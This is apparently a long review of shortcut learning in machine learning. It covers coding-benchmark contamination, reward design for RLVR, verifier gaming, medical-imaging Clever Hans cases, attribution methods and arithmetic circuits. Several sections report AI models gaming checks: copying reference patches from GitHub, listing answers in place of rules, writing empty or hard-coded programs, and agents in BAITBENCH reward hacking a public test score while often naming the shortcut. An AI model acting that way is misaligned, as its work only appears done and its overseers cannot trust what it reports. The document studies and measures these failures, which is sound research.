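A model can also produce a correct patch without working out the solution itself. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the testers blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Stronger tests could not have caught the copying, because the copied code was correct. The new version of the benchmark cuts off network access, deletes the project history that contains the fix, and undoes any changes a model makes to the tests. An automated audit of the old version had sent 387 of its 731 tasks to engineers for revision, for reasons that included mismatches between the instructions and the tests.

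Tests can also reject correct programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, another training collection. The auditors counted a task as faulty in this way only if they had an actual patch that followed the task description but failed the tests. They found such a patch for 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Two language models from different companies served as judges, and they agreed on 963 of these tasks.

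Adding tests to close a gap can make this second problem worse. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote tests to repair faulty tasks, 61.9% of the attempts were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

### Turning test results into rewards

The simplest reward is the all-or-nothing score. A linear reward is k/T, where k is the number of tests passed and T is the total. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, use a squared reward,

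$$R = \left(\frac{k^*}{T}\right)^2,$$

where k* is the number of tests the program passes before its first failure. The table compares the three for ten tests, assuming that the program fails every test after its first failure.

| Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

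With the squared reward, the first test adds 0.01 and the last adds 0.19, so a program gains most from the tests that are hardest to reach. The order of the tests also matters, because a program that fails only the first test gets 0.

The reward isn't what the model learns from directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR method, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward R is compared with the rest of its group:

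$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all the solutions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose that a group has eight programs, and one earns 0.6 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.075 and the (population) standard deviation is 0.198, so the advantage of the best program is

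$$\frac{0.6 - 0.075}{0.198} \approx 2.65.$$

If that program had passed every test and earned 1, the mean would be 0.125, the standard deviation 0.331 and the advantage again 2.65. The size of the reward cancels out, so in a group of G programs where only one earns anything, that program's advantage is always √(G − 1), even if its reward is 0.01. Squaring a reward of 0.6 to get 0.36 therefore doesn't change the advantage in such a group.

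The size of a partial reward matters when another program in the group does better. If one program earns 1, another earns 0.6 and the other six earn 0, the advantages of the first two are 2.22 and 1.11. With 0.36 in place of 0.6, they are 2.48 and 0.57. With an all-or-nothing reward, the second program earns 0 and its advantage is −0.38. Partial rewards thus have their strongest effect on problems that the model can't yet solve, where no correct program lowers the advantage of the partly correct ones. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward matters even when only one program in the group earns any. In the example with one successful program, the advantage is then 0.525 for a reward of 0.6 and 0.875 for a reward of 1.

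### When partial rewards help and when they backfire

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in less common languages such as Lua and Fortran. Their usual reward was all-or-nothing. In two extra runs on Lua, they also gave a partial reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The average partial reward then grew faster than the average full reward. The models often labeled their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". In other trials that rewarded programs for running without errors or for passing the tests shown in the problem, models learned to write empty programs or to hard-code the expected outputs.

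On 105 problems held out from training, the two models with the partial reward solved 13.33% and 15.62%, compared with 24.76% for the model with the all-or-nothing reward. On a second benchmark, based on LiveCodeBench, they solved 18.57% and 20.16%, compared with 23.00%. The second comparison is weak because two more all-or-nothing runs with the same main settings scored 19.87% and 21.58% there, so one of the partial-reward models did better than one of the all-or-nothing models. Both partial-reward models also improved on the 11% that the model scored before training. The partial reward evidently led the models to write worthless programs, but the loss of ability is less certain.

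Fu and colleagues argue for graded rewards. If a problem is so hard that the model never solves it, an all-or-nothing reward is always 0 and the model can't learn from that problem. They trained the same model with three different rewards and tested it on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, with these results in percent:

| Reward | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
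| All-or-nothing | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Graded rewards have a fairly large advantage over all-or-nothing rewards. The difference of about two points between linear and squared rewards could be due to chance, because repeated runs in *Agnostics* differ by at least as much.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, make the same argument about hard problems and also reward programs that pass no tests. Their reward for correctness is 0.2 for a program with valid syntax, 0.4 if it runs and 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They chose these stages because about a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, often when the code computed a value but didn't print it. But a program that prints "0" for every problem earns at least 0.6.

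Their results can't settle the matter because they tested each model on 20 problems, the best model passed at least one test on a single problem, and they didn't train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison. The average rewards they report are also lower than their scheme allows. If 45% of a model's programs have valid syntax, the model's average correctness score from the stages is at least 0.09. Weighting this by 0.6 and adding 0.4 for code with no security warnings gives a total of at least 0.454, but they report 0.40.

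*Agnostics* and *RefineRL* differ mainly in how much a program has to do to earn partial credit. In *Agnostics*, any program that runs could earn the 0.2, including one that ignores the problem. In *RefineRL*, a program has to give correct outputs, and the problems came from the collection that He and colleagues had built with harder tests. Partial credit, like credit for single digits, measures progress only if a shortcut can't easily earn it.

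Even credit for passing tests can fail this condition. Suppose a problem has 20 tests, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. A program that always prints "yes" earns a linear reward of 0.5. If the tests are in random order, its squared reward averages less than 0.01, and half the time it is exactly 0 because the first test requires a "no". When GRPO divides by the standard deviation and no other program in the group earns anything, training strengthens this program unless its reward is exactly 0. Both rewards also combine the tests into one number, unlike lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test at a time.

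A model also doesn't always need partial credit to get started. Before training, the model in *Agnostics* wrote only 158 correct Fortran programs in 32 tries at each of 5,369 problems, so it solved at most 3% of the problems even once. During training with the all-or-nothing reward, 6.64% of its programs were correct. Its score on the LiveCodeBench problems in Fortran rose from about 0% to 15%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues added programming advice to the training prompts to help the model begin, but left it out of the final test.

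### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A model can satisfy a verifier without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and sees which ones travel east. It must then write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers, as in "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east".

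To detect this, the researchers used isomorphic perturbation testing. They renamed every train and car but kept properties such as colour, then checked the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed one.

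Each model received 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. These models are no longer current, but the differences between them are informative. The last column shows how many of the 250 hardest puzzles each model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, all puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Solved, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
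| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts of this kind are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR used these shortcuts, but neither did two of the OLMo models trained with it. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 provide a better comparison, because OLMo-3.1 is a version of OLMo-3 with more RLVR training.

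Some answers worded the list like a rule, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". The researchers suggest that training may have pushed models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, so the model worded its list as one.

To find out whether the original check causes the shortcut, the researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed check. In the first run, the model scored about the same on both checks until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept rising while its score on the renamed check stopped improving. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed almost equal throughout. This is good evidence that the original check led the model to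 the shortcut, although it comes from only one run of each kind.

Renaming removes the incentive for this shortcut, but not every shortcut. A model could identify each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one". A list of these descriptions would still pass after renaming, because the cars' properties stay the same. Checking the rule on new trains would expose both kinds of list.

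### Training with weak and strong tests

The same trick could exploit the gap in the puzzles every time, but the gaps in ordinary program tests are less regular. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of training a model on such tests, and registered the main questions and criteria before collecting the results. The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. One set of training runs rewarded programs that passed these tests. The other set rewarded programs that passed about 105 extra tests per task from the EvalPlus project instead. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters), the 400 training steps and the five random seeds.

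The models trained with weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on 292 new tasks scored with strong tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, which is within the 1.5-point limit Zhang set in advance.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because training improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new tasks. A loss of 0.74 points would be a sizeable part of that gain. In a study by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning with better tests did produce better models, on harder problems from programming contests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

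Many of the extra rewards went to wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task didn't allow or a time limit. The confirmed share of wrong programs had been 68.84% under the first version of the rules for judging them, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the strong tests.

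False positives made up about the same share of rewards at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. In two other small models, the share didn't rise over 800 steps either, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four points.

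Because the errors already existed, a quick check could find the affected tasks before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated how many of those that passed the weak tests were false positives, meaning that they failed the strong tests. On tasks where this check found false positives, 45.9% of the programs later rewarded were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Improving the tests for just 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

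### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments report gaps that measure different things. The 3.5 points in the train puzzles are the difference between two rewards for the same answers during training, so they are more comparable to Zhang's 8.37 points than to the 0.20. Helff and colleagues did not test whether the model with the weak reward was worse at finding rules in new puzzles. But the gap in their experiment grew during training, while the share of false positives in Zhang's stayed flat.

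The most likely reason is that listing works on every puzzle, so each reward for it on one puzzle makes the model more likely to use it on the others. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests for one Python task is usually useless for other tasks. In the largest group of confirmed errors that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to strengthen.

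If a verifier makes mistakes at random, a simple calculation shows why training can still work. Suppose that it accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong programs and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for a wrong program and 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so what matters is the difference,

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.6. Correct programs receive higher rewards on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

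Experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe mostly fit this prediction. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

The calculation doesn't apply when a model can trigger the error on purpose. In one arithmetic experiment in the survey, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar error worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. The low rate of false positives at the start of the train puzzles therefore did not predict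 what happened after step 250.

Other differences may also have contributed. The experiment with train puzzles used a larger model that reasons before answering, and in the tests of finished models, most shortcuts appeared on puzzles that were hard to solve without one. Most of the MBPP tasks are easy by comparison. The two results don't contradict each other, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of gap with the same model and tasks.

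### Shortcuts planted in the data

A user can also give an AI agent the goal of getting a high test score. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build prediction models and improve their scores on a public test set. Each task had a planted shortcut that raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test set.

One task works like predicting electricity use for a set of households. The value to predict, y, is

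$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a fixed set of weights, and b_e is an amount specific to household e. The measurements don't reveal b_e. But the same households appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate y by averaging a household's earlier values. The hidden test set has only new households, for which no earlier values exist. In the second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training examples, and an agent can copy their answers.

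In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so nothing can predict them. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many models and keeping the luckiest. The smallest version has 20 public test examples, and the best of 100 unrelated models gets at least 15 of them right 88% of the time. With 20,000 examples, the best of 100 would score only about 51%.

Language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent had raised its score illegitimately. The rate was 82.5% on the household task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Across models, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the flagged runs on the first two tasks, the typical prediction error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 in the other runs. The judges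 had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

Whether averaging a household's earlier values is a shortcut depends on how people will use the predictions. An electricity company that wants forecasts for its existing customers should use their past bills. In half of the runs, the agents' instructions were only to improve the public score, with no hint that new households mattered, so "reward hacking" is a harsh description of what the agents did.

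The other half are better evidence, because their instructions warned against relying on duplicates or on the same households appearing in both sets. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. The agents were usually aware of the problem. For six of the seven, the large majority of flagged runs contained a passage where the agent named the shortcut or questioned its own method.

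## Inspecting models and testing them at new sites

The agents in BAITBENCH often named the shortcut they were using, but an image classifier outputs only a label. Researchers have to work out from its internal calculations what the label depended on. Attribution methods do this by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to the prediction. For an image, the scores form a map showing which pixels contributed most.

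### Tracing a prediction back to the input

The simplest methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation instead, which divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts with the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its score R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

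$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

Suppose a picture gets a "horse" score of 10, with 6 coming through unit A and 4 through unit B. If pixel 1 supplied two-thirds of A's input, and pixel 2 supplied the other third and all of B's input, then pixel 1 gets a score of 4 and pixel 2 gets 2 + 4 = 6. The pixel scores always add up to the output score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately on the standard test. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but in some pictures the older classifier's maps highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The test pictures had them too, so relying on the tag did not lower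 the classifier's test score.

The researchers then edited pictures to check what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but barely affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. They computed a map for every horse picture, shrank the maps to the same size and ran a clustering algorithm that sorted them into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on source tags in the last two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The clustering therefore revealed the use of source tags without anyone having to specify what to look for.

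It also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they read the maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software adds at the edges to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. A person still has to judge each group, which isn't always easy. The hurdles, for example, are good evidence of a horse but aren't part of one.

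### Models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has already learned from a large dataset without labels for any particular task. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on the same shortcut.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 from an online collection that included X-rays with and without the disease. The classifier was 88.6% accurate, with both classes given equal weight. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly. On the online collection, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of that collection's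 X-rays without the disease.

To find the cause, the researchers used a form of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays largely because both images had text-like annotations. Unlike the comparison of accuracies, this analysis didn't require knowing where each image came from.

CLIP, a general-purpose model, also relied on text, such as a logo in the corner of two pictures of garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every test picture, CLIP's accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, so the logo was only part of what it used. Two models trained in other ways relied on the truck itself, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the pictures.

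A shortcut can make a system fail when its inputs improve. In a test on pictures of factory products, Kauffmann and colleagues used a simple detector that compares each product with pictures of defect-free products. The detector missed 4% of defective products. After they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, it missed 26%, because it had relied on fine detail that the new method smoothed away.

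### How often attribution misses a planted shortcut

Attribution methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and usually nobody knows which is right. Google researchers Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by planting the shortcut themselves. In one version, they added two nonsense words to some film reviews and set the label by which word came first. Filippova and Ebert's 2022 summary of the same title gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes first. Neither word affects the label on its own.

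Models trained with these reviews correctly classified almost 100% of new reviews with planted words, while models trained on the original reviews got 50% right, so the first group must have been using the planted words. A good attribution method should rank those two words above all others. The table shows the share of planted words missing from the top two places for BERT and for an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time.

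| Attribution method | Missed in BERT | Missed in LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size: how sensitive the output is to each word | 0% | 49% |
| Gradient times input: sensitivity multiplied by the word's numerical representation | 69% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients: sensitivity averaged along a path from a blank input to the real one | 29% | 29% |
| LIME: a simple formula fitted to the outputs after hiding random words | 23% | 15% |

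The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. A method that worked on an easy shortcut could also fail on a harder one. Gradient times input found every planted word in the LSTM when a single word determined the label. In long film reviews where that word counted only alongside a second one, the same method missed 65% of the planted words. Even a poor score may give a developer a useful hint, because a method that always finds one of the two words and never the other would miss 50%.

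Filippova and Ebert recommend gradient size for BERT, where it missed at most 13% across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. These figures come from one training run per model and cover only shortcuts made of particular words. Highlighting words would do little to reveal a shortcut that depends on how two sentences relate, such as the word overlap in HANS.

Bastings and colleagues also knew which words to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when testers don't know which shortcut to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attribution maps highlighted the visible tag when it was present but were unreliable for the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag for classifiers that didn't use it. A map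 can't highlight a tag on a picture that has none, so testers who don't know about the tag have to happen to examine pictures that contain it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers with a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, it was 3 with each of three explanation methods. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with only one method, which measures the effect of a concept that the user chooses in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compares explanation methods in a different way and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

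### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Researchers can test a model at a new hospital without guessing what the shortcut is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

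They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, but only about 20% of the other X-rays. A program that knows only the hospital ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. If both are from the same hospital, it gets half credit for a tie. Its AUC is therefore about

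$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86.$$

A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on this test set. That figure was misleading, because the AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where identifying the hospital doesn't help because every X-ray comes from the same one. In Indiana the network's AUC was 0.815, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on one hospital.

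A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Attribution maps showed that it could use a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. But most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the marker would not have removed the shortcut.

To test whether pneumonia networks rely on which hospital a patient came from, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was the same in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

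| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better at the original hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is clear.

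Early COVID-19 systems could use an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed a common way of building them, taking every positive X-ray from the online collection that Kauffmann and colleagues later used and every negative one from the NIH. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can "just learn to recognize datasets". The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the American and online ones, even though the positive and negative examples they were trained on came from the same region.

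In this case, inspecting the models and testing them at new sites gave consistent results. Attribution maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that show the patient's left or right side. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had a smaller effect.

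A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it to improve its predictions at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

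DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion depends on the assumption that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance at the new hospitals.

### Different patients or a shortcut?

A model can do worse at a new hospital without using any shortcut. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. It will detect 88% of all cases at a hospital where 80% are severe, but only 67% where 20% are severe. Comparing severe and mild cases separately would show that its detection rate for each was the same at both hospitals.

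Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a set that extended to January 2022. The patients and the disease may have changed between the two sets, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut.

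Sites can also differ in what they count as a positive case. Many of the online X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' study came from scientific publications, which tend to show clear signs of disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, which rules out this explanation but not other differences between the hospitals. The marker swaps are better evidence of a shortcut because the lungs in the image stayed the same.

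Testers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property is available as a shortcut. Networks of this kind could separate the X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not those in three collections that medical professionals put together.

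### Newer medical models

The same problem affects recent foundation models. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes PathoROB, a test of 20 tissue-image models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models organised the patches more by medical centre than by biology. In controlled experiments that tied the centre to the label, greater access to technical cues about the centre was associated with classification errors.

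The review warns that finding information about the hospital inside a model doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on it. A model may encode the scanner, the patient's sex and the disease, while a classifier built on it uses only the disease. The review recommends testing for dependence by changing the suspected cue while preserving the medical content, then checking whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this for single X-rays by swapping markers, and Zech and colleagues did something similar for whole hospitals using five sets of patients.

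*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) reports that brain-scan models fail on new datasets because they encode image content differently in each dataset. Such a failure need not involve a shortcut, since a classifier could rely on the right anatomy and still fail if the model represents that anatomy differently in scans from another hospital.

### Circuits for arithmetic

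An attribution map can show that a prediction depended on a tag, but not how a model calculates. Any correct method for a subtraction such as 226 − 68 must use both numbers, so highlighting them reveals little about the method the model used. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the small part of a network responsible for most of its performance on a task and try to explain what each piece does.

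Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models that answered arithmetic problems without written steps. To find the important components, they ran a model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activity with the saved version. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely and the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component mattered.

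The researchers checked the resulting circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer, on a scale where 0 is the result with every component replaced and 1 is the result with the model intact. The circuit scored 0.96 for Llama3-8B. The researchers used only problems the model had solved, so the score describes the model's successes better than its mistakes.

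Most of the computation took place in a few units in the later layers. One unit became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to simple properties of the inputs, such as whether the first number was even. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units to at least one such narrow rule, or heuristic.

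Heuristics that are too vague on their own can give an exact answer together. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. To test whether the model depended on its heuristics, the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. Switching off units from several heuristics that applied to the same problem had a much larger effect.

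Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor pure memorisation. The method isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a large enough set of heuristics could be right on every problem in its range. Llama3-8B made mistakes, but the circuit explains them poorly. On average, problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristic units than those it got right, and the units' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker. Charton, by contrast, could predict nearly all of the GCD networks' answers from inputs and outputs alone.

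The researchers also defined the categories of heuristic themselves, and a unit needed only about a 60% overlap with a category to count. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to use. A model that reads digits separately might calculate differently.

Small networks can learn a general algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied transformers trained on modular addition, which gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this works like a clock: five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, using identities such as

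$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

Here ω is 2πk/p for some whole number k. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. It adds the results for several values of k, so the right answer scores further above the others. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the calculation and observing the effect. They also found that the method develops gradually inside the network before accuracy suddenly rises, much like the hidden progress on parity problems.

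*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images of the answers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to quite different mechanisms, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task.

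Modular addition also has few enough inputs to test them all. With p = 100, checking all 10,000 pairs would prove that a network is right without any inspection. Inspection adds an explanation of how the network gets its answers. That would be more valuable for a language model, which nobody can test on every input, but the account of Llama3-8B's arithmetic is far less complete. Circuit analysis also requires access to a model's internal activity, which most outsiders don't have for commercial models. Written reasoning is easier to read, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that it is becoming less reliable as evidence because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

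## Trials of ways to prevent shortcuts

Developers have tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training data, the quantity that training minimises, or the verifier that gives out rewards. They can also require a proof of each answer without trying to change how the model reaches it.

### Changing the training data

If the cows in training photographs nearly always stand on grass, the obvious remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand. Rebalancing makes every combination of label and suspected cue equally common, so the cue alone no longer predicts the label. A developer can collect more of the rare examples, repeat existing ones, or discard common ones.

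Balancing a training set by discarding examples can waste most of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds collection by placing photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water and land. Most backgrounds matched the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. Discarding pictures until all four combinations were equally common would leave 224, less than 5% of the total. Repeating the 56 pictures instead would keep all the data, but a large network can memorise them.

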